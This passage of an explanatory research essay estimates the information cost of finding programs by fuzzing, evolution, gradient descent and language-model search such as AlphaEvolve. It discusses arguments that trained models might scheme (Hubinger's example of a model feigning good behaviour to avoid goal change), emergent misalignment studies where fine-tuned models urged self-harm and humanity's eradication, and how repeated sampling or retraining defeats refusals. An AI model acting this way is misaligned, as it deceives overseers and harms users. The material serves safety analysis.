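| 1 | 28 | 756 |
| 2 | 14 | 10,206 |
| 4 | 7 | 3.7 million |
| 7 | 4 | 42 billion |
| 14 | 2 | 2.2 × 10^20 |
| 28 | 1 | 1.2 × 10^40 |

The number of tests needed depends mostly on the size of the largest block. A single reward at the halfway point brings the line within the budget of 5 × 10^23 tests. The same is true of a worm like Slammer at the 150 bits assumed earlier, because two jumps of 75 bits take about 2^76 tests, which is within the budget.

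Partial credit brings a search closer to a dangerous program only if the test rewards steps towards that program. There is no reason to expect a test for sorting numbers to reward the first half of a computer worm.

Zalewski gives an example of a target with no intermediate steps. A program reads a 14-character password from a file, compares the whole password with the correct one in a single operation, and stops if they differ. A password with 13 correct characters gets the same response as one with none, so the fuzzer can't tell when it is getting closer. There are 95^14 possible passwords, about 5 × 10^27 (92 bits). Even a search that used the full budget would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the right one.

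If the program compared one character at a time and took a new path after each match, a fuzzer that tried the characters in turn would need at most 14 × 95 = 1,330 tries. The password and the number of possibilities are the same in both cases. Similarly, the number of possible programs doesn't show whether a search is guided by partial success.

A search can sometimes reward partial success even when its test does not, but this takes extra trials. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated organisms with 20 genes, where only one combination out of about a million had any advantage. Each organism could try out settings for some of its genes during its life, while the rest were fixed at birth. Organisms with more of their fixed genes right tended to find the combination sooner and leave more offspring.

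*Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) examines how well learning during life works as the number of genes, L, grows. It speeds up evolution when each organism can make about 2^(L/2) guesses, which is about a thousand for 20 genes but 2^100 for 200. Learning halves the exponent, which helps greatly with small targets but leaves large ones out of reach.

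### The evolution of human intelligence

Biological evolution produced human intelligence through blind variation and selection. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine the argument that engineers should therefore be able to produce it too, perhaps by running an evolutionary search on a computer.

They estimate how much computation it would take to repeat the relevant part of evolution. They put the number of neurons (nerve cells) alive at any one time at about 10^25, mostly in insects, and assume that nervous systems have been evolving for a billion years. Simulating this within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron is. (Their inputs seem to give about 10^34 for the low end.) A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so even 10^31 operations per second comes to 3 × 10^38 operations,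 around 600 billion times the budget of 5 × 10^26.

A deliberate search could need much less computation than evolution did. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. A reduction of 12 orders of magnitude would bring their lowest estimate within the budget, while their highest would need a reduction of about 25. A simulation might also need a realistic environment, which would add to the computation.

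The estimate also assumes that evolution's success on Earth was not a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life get there. In the other, there is no such path, and only one planet in 10^1000 succeeds. Either way, everyone who asks how hard the search was lives on a planet where it succeeded. Because of this observation selection effect, we may learn little about the difficulty from our own existence.

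Philosophers disagree about how much our existence tells us. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Every member of that group comes from a successful planet, so our existence does not favour either possibility. If we add the self-indication assumption, our existence favours theories with more observers. This multiplies the odds of the smooth path over the fluke by 10^1000, which would outweigh almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation.

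Other animals provide evidence that depends less on this dispute. Octopuses and humans share a tiny wormlike ancestor that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from our ancestors after that. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities on separate branches. If those abilities had required extraordinary luck, we would not expect them to arise several times on one planet. But no other living species has reached the human level, so the last steps could still be very hard. The wormlike ancestor already had a simple nervous system, which evolved only once, so luck may have played a large part in that step too.

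## Gradient descent as a search over programs

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, and developers train them with gradient descent, which makes more use of partial success than evolutionary search does. It calculates which way to change every adjustable part of the program instead of trying random changes. The harms considered here come from using a trained model, which might give dangerous advice or work against its developers.

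### The program in the weights

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The code that evaluates the formula can be as short as microgpt's and stays the same throughout training. The weights determine what the network does with an input, so they hold the learned program, and each setting of them is a candidate program.

The test is the loss, a number that rises as the network's answers on the training examples get worse. Suppose a network has a single weight w, predicts w × x, and starts with w = 1. Its only training example has x = 2 and the correct answer 6. The network predicts 2, so the loss, here the squared error, is (2 − 6)^2 = 16. The slope of the loss is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so the loss falls as w rises. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope. If it moves by a tenth of the slope, w rises by 1.6 to 2.6. The new prediction is 5.2 and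 the loss is 0.64. A few more steps bring w close to 3.

In a network with millions of weights, backpropagation calculates the slope of the loss with respect to every weight at once, using only a few times as much computation as running the network.

Chance enters mainly through the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Together these determine how likely each finished network is, and this is the proposal distribution that matters for safety. The number of proposals, N, can be very small, because a developer may train a large model from scratch only a few times. A dangerous behaviour is then a serious risk only if a single training run has a substantial chance of producing it. A behaviour that appears in one run in a hundred has an information content of less than seven bits.

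### The volume of a behaviour

The volume of a behaviour is the share of weight settings that produce it. Weights can take a continuous range of values, so measuring this share requires a probability distribution, usually the one from which the starting weights are drawn. The volume is then the probability that an untrained network shows the behaviour. It plays the same role for weights as density does for programs.

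Many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. If a layer contains 40 interchangeable units, they can appear in about 8 × 10^47 different orders without changing what the network does. Some weights also have no effect, like the ignored bits on the toy computer. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a set of handwritten digits in which several pixels are never used, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value.

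A behaviour that leaves many weights free to vary takes up a large volume of weight space. If simple behaviours leave more weights free, then drawing weights at random favours them, much as a simplicity prior does.

### Random weights and simple functions

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tested this with functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. The team drew random weights 100 million times for a network with ten layers, each 40 units wide, and recorded which function each draw produced. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how well a standard compression method shortened its list of answers.

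A uniform draw would give every function a probability of 2^-128. With random weights, the probability of a function of complexity K instead fell roughly as 2^-K, so each extra bit of complexity halved it. But the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity.

A bias toward simple functions must be strong enough to outweigh the greater number of complex ones. Suppose the probability of a function fell as 2^(−0.8K). A function with 100 more bits of complexity would be 2^80 times less likely, but there would be 2^100 times as many such functions, so together they would turn up about a million times as often as the simpler ones. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in a network by drawing its starting weights from a range eight times as wide. The simplest functions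 were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but most of the functions the network produced were complex.

They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 answers and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions agree with the training answers. A learner that picked one of these uniformly at random would get about half of the test answers right, and only about one in 220 billion of the functions gets at least 58 right. The network with the stronger bias made far fewer test errors than the other when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

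Mingard and colleagues tested whether training favors functions that occupy more of the weight space. They calculated how complex the functions would be if someone drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training answers. For both networks, the result closely matched the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found in 1,000 runs. Larger networks that classified digits and photographs showed the same general pattern, though they were too large for the full calculation.

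### How much the optimiser adds

The optimiser is the procedure that changes the weights, here some form of gradient descent. If volume alone explained which networks training finds, replacing the optimiser with blind guessing should give similar networks, only far more slowly. Scherlis and Belrose describe a 2022 test of this by Chiang and colleagues, whose "guess and check" method drew random weights until a network fitted the training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. The tasks had to be very simple, because blind guessing would never have finished on harder ones.

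Other researchers think the optimiser matters more. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein compared randomly drawn and trained networks in 2024, using small amounts of training data. They found that wider networks generalised better because of gradient descent, not the architecture (the way the network's parts are arranged). Making networks deeper had a similar effect on random and trained networks, so the architecture seemed responsible for that effect.

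The 2023 preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, by Mingard and colleagues, credits much of the progress of models such as GPT-4 to biases beyond simplicity. The version published in 2025 adds that these biases probably come from the optimiser. So although the evidence for a simplicity bias is good for small networks, it can't settle what a large language model will learn.

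Scherlis and Belrose also call the strongest form of the volume hypothesis "likely false" for real networks. In that form, training amounts to a random draw from the starting distribution, with extra weight for low loss. But gradient descent moves fastest where the loss is steepest, so the finished weights don't spread evenly over a region of good solutions. Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker version more plausible, in which training still favours larger regions over smaller ones even if it doesn't sample evenly within each.

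### The odds of drawing a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimated how likely random weights are to reproduce a given trained network. They start from the trained weights, pick a random direction and measure how far they can move before the network's predictions change by more than a small amount. They repeat this in many directions to estimate the size of the region around the trained network, which they call its local volume.

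The raw estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small. In a space with millions of dimensions, most of the region's volume lies along a few directions where the region extends far, and random samples tend to miss them. Scherlis and Belrose partly correct for this by sampling flatter directions more often, using information that popular optimisers already record during training. They say it is still unclear how accurate the corrected estimates are.

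The estimated probability that a blind draw would produce Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, is one in 10^360,000,000. That corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits of information (about 39 bits per weight), far more than the 79 bits that the budget covers. Yet training produced this network without difficulty, so the probability of a blind draw is practically useless as a guide to what gradient descent can find.

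The estimate also mostly describes one trained model rather than a class of them. It counts only networks that make nearly the same predictions as that model and that can be reached in a straight line from its weights. This leaves out networks with the same units in a different order, as well as other language models that are just as good. Including the reordered copies would hardly change the estimate, since even 10^10,000 of them would barely affect an exponent of 360 million. The estimate could change much more if it included every network that predicts text equally well, but nobody has measured that volume.

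Scherlis and Belrose used the same method to compare a normal image classifier with a deliberately corrupted one, each with 3.4 million weights. They corrupted the second network by adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. It still did well on its training images but generalised worse to new ones. By the end of training, it had a smaller local volume than the normal network, which suggests that its behaviour contained more information. Its volume had been the larger of the two until about 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images began to diverge.

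The difference also showed up on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably. Scherlis and Belrose hope the method might one day detect hidden misbehaviour in a model. So far they have tested it on a network that makes mistakes on certain images, which is very different from a model that conceals a plan. The corrupted network's smaller volume also didn't stop training from finding it once the loss rewarded the corruption.

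### Counting minds and goals

Counting arguments for danger make similar assumptions about proposal distributions. Predicting that a developer will build a hostile mind requires a proposal distribution. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, with its 2^trillion possible minds, didn't need one because it was about which minds are possible.

Gyges finds that prediction in later texts. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" (a random ranking of outcomes) would do nothing that people consider worthwhile. In a 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that an advanced AI's preferences would match ours, however developers train it. Gyges reads this as assuming that an AI's goals are drawn almost uniformly from all possible goals. Some defenders say that the size of the space was only ever meant to show that a hostile AI is possible,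 not how likely one is.

Gyges says that the nearest real equivalent to drawing a mind at random would be to set up a large network and never train it, and that such a network outputs nothing or white noise. Mingard and colleagues' results suggest that simple functions would be common too, but none of these would threaten anyone. Gyges also finds it ironic that the 2008 essay mentions AIXI to show how vast and strange the space of minds is, since AIXI's simplicity prior makes the number of complicated possibilities matter much less.

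Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* makes a narrower argument about schemers, which are models that behave well in training because they expect this to protect their goals and help them gain power later. Carlsmith argues that more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, because a very wide range of long-term goals would give a model a motive to scheme, while only a few particular goals would make it behave well for the intended reason. He treats this as a rough reason to take scheming seriously and estimates its probability at about 25% if developers use ordinary training methods on sufficiently capable models.

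Good performance in training doesn't reveal a model's goal. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Hubinger gives the example of a model that learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. The model might have learned to look for the exit or the arrow, and both goals produce the same behaviour in these mazes. They lead to different behaviour only in a new maze where the arrow is somewhere in the middle. Hubinger argues that the biases of the training process then determine which goal the model has. A capable model whose goal was to reach the arrow might even recognise that it was in training and go to the exit to avoid having its goal changed.

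Belrose and Pope object that the counting argument for scheming, if it worked, would also show that neural networks always overfit, meaning that they do well on their training examples and fail on new ones. Far more functions fit the training examples and do badly on the rest than fit them and do well on the rest. If this reasoning held, a trained network in Mingard and colleagues' experiment would get only half of the unseen answers right, but the networks trained on simple targets did much better.

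Hubinger and others replied that this criticism applies to counting functions, whereas they would count programs under a simplicity prior. A program that memorises 64 arbitrary answers needs about 64 bits to store them, while one that applies a simple rule might need only 20 bits. The simpler program would then have about 2^44 times the weight of the memorising one. This prior therefore gives more weight to networks that generalise, so the overfitting objection no longer works.

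A simplicity prior removes most of the advantage that scheming gets from being compatible with many goals. Suppose that honest and scheming programs share the same B bits of general ability. Suppose also that 2^m goals lead to scheming, that each takes m bits to describe, and that the reasoning needed to scheme takes another s bits. Each scheming program then has a weight of 2^-(B + m + s). There are 2^m of them, so their combined weight is 2^-(B + s), which doesn't depend on the number of goals. If an honest program needs h bits to describe the goal its developers intended, its weight is 2^-(B + h), so schemers have more combined weight only if s is smaller than h.

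Hubinger has argued that the comparison could well favour scheming, because human intentions are complicated to describe. The argument is coherent, but nobody has measured s or h. A large language model also has to learn a lot about human intentions to predict text, so h may be smaller than it seems. Of these arguments, Hubinger's uses the most realistic proposal distribution, since it resembles the one that Mingard and colleagues measured in small networks. But the argument still depends on gradient descent behaving roughly like a draw from that distribution, which is in doubt for large models.

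Gyges asks which minds developers can reach from where they are, which is a better question than how many minds are possible. Gyges writes that as long as developers take small steps, it is "very hard to see how this goes suddenly wrong". This optimistic answer needs evidence about what small steps do.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In a study reported in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model a little extra training, on code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and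 colleagues) reports that a survey of experts before the result came out showed it was highly unexpected.

A model can fit such training data in two ways. It can write insecure code and otherwise behave as before (the narrow solution), or it can become harmful more generally (the broad solution). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues had earlier found the broad solution much easier to reach on measures of efficiency and stability, although it might seem to require a much bigger change. We would expect this if the broad solution had the larger local volume, assuming stability means that a solution survives small disturbances to its weights.

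Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by training a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They wanted a run that learned the advice as well as the others but did less damage elsewhere. They found no meaningful example, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as they collected more answers. All the runs may have reached the same solution, so the experiment doesn't prove that a narrow one is rare. In most of their other experiments too, misalignment increased as the model learned its narrow task better.

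Training data can cause broad misalignment without looking especially malicious. The same team fine-tuned models on either the highest-voted or the most downvoted answers to the same chemistry questions from a question-and-answer website. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more.

Even broad misalignment is stronger on some prompts than on others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on various combinations of four harmful datasets, twelve in all, and tested them on 822 user prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each prompt was to the training data in the model's internal representation, the numbers it calculates while reading a prompt. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the later answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm (−1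 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly). They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each network, so the measure would predict individual answers less well.

The format of the data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. A developer who tested only one format could therefore seriously misjudge the risk of a dataset.

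One proposed explanation for why the broad solution is easy to reach is that safe behaviour in many areas depends on shared internal features. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests that weakening these features while training on code would weaken them everywhere else too. Training would then have to do extra work to protect the other areas. But a single shared mechanism seems unlikely, because Li and colleagues found that the internal changes depend on the data. Models trained on bad medical and financial advice changed in similar ways, while the changes from insecure code had little in common with either. Removing the change caused by insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model give more misaligned answers.

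Some of the reported effects are also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment and at first found that a handful of good examples reversed it almost immediately. Most of this rapid recovery came from a difference in answer length between the two datasets. When the lengths were matched, the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

The main effect survives careful controls. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on thirteen datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions from the same subject area as the training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the bad answers were responsible, not fine-tuning in general. They trained each model only once on each dataset,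 so they can't tell how much the results vary from run to run. Some models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment differed greatly in what they did wrong.

Domingues and colleagues conclude that it "remains open" why narrow training has such wide effects. But the experiments already give a much better estimate of q than counting does. Harmful networks may be extraordinarily rare among random weights, yet some are only a short training run away from a model in everyday use, and training on the wrong examples repeatedly produces them.

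## Search by language models that write code

A language model, itself produced by gradient descent, can propose programs for another search. Its proposals resemble programs people write, so the search is further from uniform than one that uses a simplicity prior. The harm considered here is mainly damage to computers and networks, whether requested by someone or caused by a program written for another purpose.

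### The same program in fewer bits

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word or part of one, and a typical model chooses from about 100,000 of them. At four characters per token, a 300-line program has about 3,000 tokens. Specifying each token by a uniform choice among 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, so the whole program takes about 50,000 bits. That is already less than the 79,000 bits needed to choose each character uniformly, because most tokens are strings that people often write.

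A trained model gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its information content is

−log2 p(x) = −Σ over t of log2 p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)).

A token with a probability of 1/2 adds one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,000 adds about ten.

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured how many bits 80 openly available models need to encode text. It used text published in July 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training, though some may have. Each sample was cut to at most 3,584 tokens, about the length of a 300-line program. Gemma-4-31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights, encoded Python code in 4.15% of its original size, or about a third of a bit per character. At that rate, a 300-line program takes about 4,000 bits.

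Most of those bits come from a small share of the tokens. In *LLM-based Source Code Compression via Thresholded Symbol Ranking*, Nardone and Ferragina (2026) had 30 mostly small models predict each next token in existing code. For most of the models, the first guess was right 70–80% of the time, and the right token was among the first 63 guesses 95–98% of the time. At those rates, about 100 tokens in a 3,000-token program would fall outside the first 63 guesses. The code came from a collection that developers use to train such models, so some of the models had probably been trained on it, which may have raised these rates.

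How predictable code is also depends on the programming language. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares 420 models trained on seven languages and estimates how unpredictable each language would be even to an ideal model. C# is the most predictable by this estimate and Python the least, which the paper attributes to Python's more varied style. C++ was also predictable for Gemma-4-31B, which needed only 3.16% of the code's storage size, or about 3,000 bits for 12,000 characters.

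Larger models may not reduce these figures much further. Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of all 80 models. For code and its documentation together, the curve levels off at about 4%, compared with an average of 4.6% for Gemma-4-31B. Much of what remains probably comes from the programmer's free choice of names, comments and layout, which no model could predict.

### Any program that works

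Even at 4,000 bits, one exact program is far too improbable for the search to find, and a language model also needs a lot of computation to propose each program. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for every token it writes, so a model with 31 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 3,000-token program. The budget of 5 × 10^26 operations would be enough for about 3 × 10^12 programs, which is only 41 bits instead of 79.

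People who use a language model to write code describe a task in a prompt and usually accept any program that does it, rather than one exact text. If 1% of the samples are acceptable, the information content of an acceptable program is log2 100, or 6.6 bits, and the search needs about 100 samples on average.

| How the search proposes programs | What counts as a hit | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice of characters | one exact 300-line text | 79,000 |
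| Uniform choice of tokens | one exact text | 50,000 |
| Model with 0.5 billion weights | one exact Python text | 7,200 |
| Gemma-4-31B | one exact Python text | 4,000 |
| Any model with a 1% success rate on the prompt | any acceptable program | 6.6 |

The last row gives the expected number of tries, because it covers all acceptable programs. It is consistent with the row above it. If every acceptable text had a probability of about 2^-4000, there would have to be about 2^3993 of them to make up 1%. Most of the 4,000 bits distinguish one acceptable program from another and do not affect whether the search succeeds.

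The prompt strongly affects which program a language model writes. A model continuing a blank page will seldom write a program that sorts numbers, but it will usually write one at once if asked. The same is true of harmful programs, so q depends on the prompt as well as the model. It can be negligible when someone asks for a sorting program and substantial when someone asks for a program that deletes files.

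### Repeated sampling

A success rate of 1% may be an average over tasks with very different rates. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, let models try the same tasks many times and measured the share of tasks that at least one sample solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of problems from real software projects with automatic tests, one model solved 15.9% of the tasks with one sample each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. The models are now old, but how the share grows with more samples is still informative.

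If every task had a 15.9% chance of success per sample, 250 samples would have solved practically all of them. Since 44% remained unsolved, many tasks must have had a success rate below 1 in 100. On average, the share of tasks solved rose by about five percentage points with each doubling of the number of samples.

Brown and colleagues report that the share of solved tasks often grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples, over four orders of magnitude. This can happen if, for example, a quarter of the tasks have a success rate of 1 in 10 per sample, a quarter 1 in 100, a quarter 1 in 1,000 and a quarter 1 in 10,000. Ten samples per task then solve about 19% of the tasks, a hundred solve 43%, a thousand solve 68% and ten thousand solve 91%. Each tenfold increase adds about a quarter of the tasks, mostly from the next-hardest group. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling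 Laws* (Levi, 2024) proposes a statistical model of this growth based on memorisation, and reports that it matches experiments on a simple generative model.

Failure on the first few samples is therefore weak evidence that a model can't produce something. A person who wants a rare harmful program also needs a way to recognise it among the failures. Brown and colleagues found that extra samples directly improve results where a computer can check the answers, as it can for code with tests.

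### Forecasting what a small sample misses

A developer who can run only a thousand queries may still be able to estimate what a hundred thousand would produce, using a method developed by Jones and colleagues. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability p, the probability that a single answer shows the behaviour. They can measure p even if no sampled answer was harmful, because they can calculate the exact probability of a chosen harmful text from the model's token probabilities.

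The method extrapolates from the worst queries. It converts each p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For high scores, the theory of extreme values suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, where a is negative. The worst of n queries should have a score that a share of about 1/n exceeds. Setting ln(1/n) = aψ + b and converting back gives

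−ln p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

The information content of the behaviour on the worst query shrinks as a power of the number of queries. Suppose it is 20 bits for the worst of 100 queries and 10 bits for the worst of 1,000. The forecast is then 5 bits for the worst of 10,000 and 2.5 bits for the worst of 100,000. The probability of the behaviour on the worst query therefore rises from about one in a million with 100 queries to 18% with 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit the line to only the ten highest scores, which makes the forecast sensitive to chance in the sample.

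The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also gave falsely reassuring underestimates 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

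Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed text or keyword. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient. They chose substances for which no query in a small sample had a success rate above 50%, and forecast whether one in a larger sample would. These forecasts were right 75% of the time. They also had a model answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under many different standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability in this test were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

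The same approach might work for program search, with the search's prompts in place of users' queries, but someone would have to define the harmful programs in advance. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that later queries come from the same distribution as early ones. An evolutionary search breaks that assumption because it builds each new prompt from its earlier successes.

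### AlphaEvolve step by step

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, combines language models with evolutionary search. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a description of the problem, a working but possibly very simple program with the parts to improve marked, and a function that scores any candidate. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, along with a few others as inspiration.
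2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, the description of the problem and any background material the user has added.
3. A language model proposes changes, usually as pairs of passages, one to find in the parent program and one to put in its place.
4. The system applies the changes and runs the new program. It can start with small, easy tests and drop a program that does badly before the expensive ones.
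5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database, where they can become part of a later prompt.

The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one, so the search can return to an approach that looked less promising at first. The version in the paper used two models, a fast one that produced many ideas and a more capable one that produced fewer but better ones.

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of samples to develop functions of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can develop programs of up to hundreds of lines, and Novikov and colleagues report that thousands of samples are enough. A few thousand is about 2^12, or 12 bits. AutoML-Zero, which made purely random changes, could test 2^43 to 2^45 programs in its largest runs, billions of times as many. The tasks were different, so this ratio doesn't measure how much the language model helps.

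In the best-known result, AlphaEvolve developed a search program that found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. A method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work needs 49. Novikov and colleagues call the 48-multiplication method the first improvement in 56 years in that setting. They also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

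Google used some of the programs in its own infrastructure. One helps decide which computer in a data centre should run a job, and Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. The function is seven lines long. Its exact text is roughly 250 characters, or about 1,600 bits, so a uniform search would have needed about 2^1,600 tries to find it. Another program sped up a calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%.

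The scheduling function also shows how restricting a program's access limits the harm it can do. The function only ranks computers that the existing scheduler has found suitable for the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a computer unable to run it.

Both the language model and the feedback mattered. Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested it on two mathematical problems. Results got worse when they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of its earlier successes, or left the background information out of the prompt. Using only a small language model also made results worse on the matrix problem. The program that found the new matrix methods came from 15 successive changes. If each change had a 1% chance of being proposed, the chance of proposing all 15 at once would be about 1 in 2^100, or 100 bits. Making them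 one at a time would take about 1,500 samples, provided the test rewarded each step.

### The successors

Other groups soon built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up paper, lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another system, CodeEvolve, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. With the same budget, it did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 problems. It also did well with models whose weights anyone can download, so this kind of search no longer depends on one company's resources.

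A good final score doesn't show how the search reached it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run had 100 rounds, which is under 7 bits' worth of tries, since 2⁷ is 128. The best program was typically only six changes away from the starting program in mathematics and four in competitive programming. Most of the remaining effort went into dead-end branches.

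The programs didn't grow much either. In mathematics, the best program was typically about a third longer than the run's starting program, and in competitive programming the length hardly changed. A limit on length would therefore have barely restricted these searches.

Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort every change into one of nine types and checked a sample of its labels by hand. The most common type was adjusting a number, such as the size of a step. The changes most likely to raise the score were making the program faster, redesigning its structure and calling an outside library, although the labels for library calls were unreliable. About 30% of the lines that the searches added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run. We would expect such repetition if a model's proposals were concentrated in a small part of the space of possible programs.

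Setting up such a search can still take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The search starts with information from their work, which the number of samples doesn't include.

### What a language model rarely proposes

The probabilities of all possible programs add up to 1, so a model that makes human-like programs more likely has to make others less likely. If a program needs a few tokens that neither the prompt nor the preceding code makes predictable, a language model has no advantage over a uniform search. For tokens drawn at random from 100,000 options, no model can average fewer than 16.6 bits per token. Three such tokens take about 50 bits, more than the 41 bits the budget covers.

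A language model may therefore be bad at finding programs that work in ways no person would think of. Some of the replicators in BFF may be examples. A uniform search finds one about every 29 million tries, and a model that had never seen the language might do worse.

However, a search can move away from human code in small steps, because each success changes the next prompt. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can find programs that differ substantially from the initial ones in form and function. Yet the changes that led to its new matrix methods included many familiar techniques, such as adding random noise and gradually altering a setting during the run. A program made of familiar parts can therefore produce a result that nobody has produced before, including a harmful one.

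### Harmful programs that resemble known ones

Computer viruses, worms and attack tools are also human-written code. Security researchers publish analyses of them, and many of the parts they contain, such as code for copying a file or opening a network connection, also appear in harmless software. A language model can therefore propose a program that resembles a known harmful one in far fewer tries than a uniform search can. The Slammer worm is about 3,000 bits long, but specifying it might take only a few dozen bits with a model that had memorised a published copy.

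Developers train models to refuse requests for harmful programs, which lowers q. If this training cuts the success rate of a request from 1 in 2 to 1 in 2,000, it adds about 10 bits. That will stop someone who tries a few times by hand, but not someone who can collect thousands of samples automatically. Jones and colleagues found that a query the model usually refuses can sometimes produce useful instructions if it is repeated often enough. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also limit N by blocking users who keep making such requests. It can't limit N for a model that people have downloaded, and they can retrain that model to stop refusing.

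A language model's refusals do little to prevent accidents, because nobody searching for a useful program asks for harm. Ordinary code often deletes files to clear temporary data, so a language model will often write commands that do this. Most of these commands are harmless, but one with the wrong folder name could erase someone's work. Anyone running such a search can estimate how often harmful deletions occur by running a sample of the programs on an isolated machine, but the rate may be very different for another model or task.

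### The cost of finding software flaws

A new worm also needs a flaw that lets it into other people's computers. Finding a usable flaw is often harder than writing the code that makes copies, because careful administrators have already repaired the best-known ones. The search for flaws suits repeated sampling, since a computer can often check automatically whether a suspected flaw is real.

In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA announced the results of a contest for automated systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software. The finalists' systems, which combined language models with older methods such as fuzzing, found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 that were already in the software. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the same work probably costs less now.

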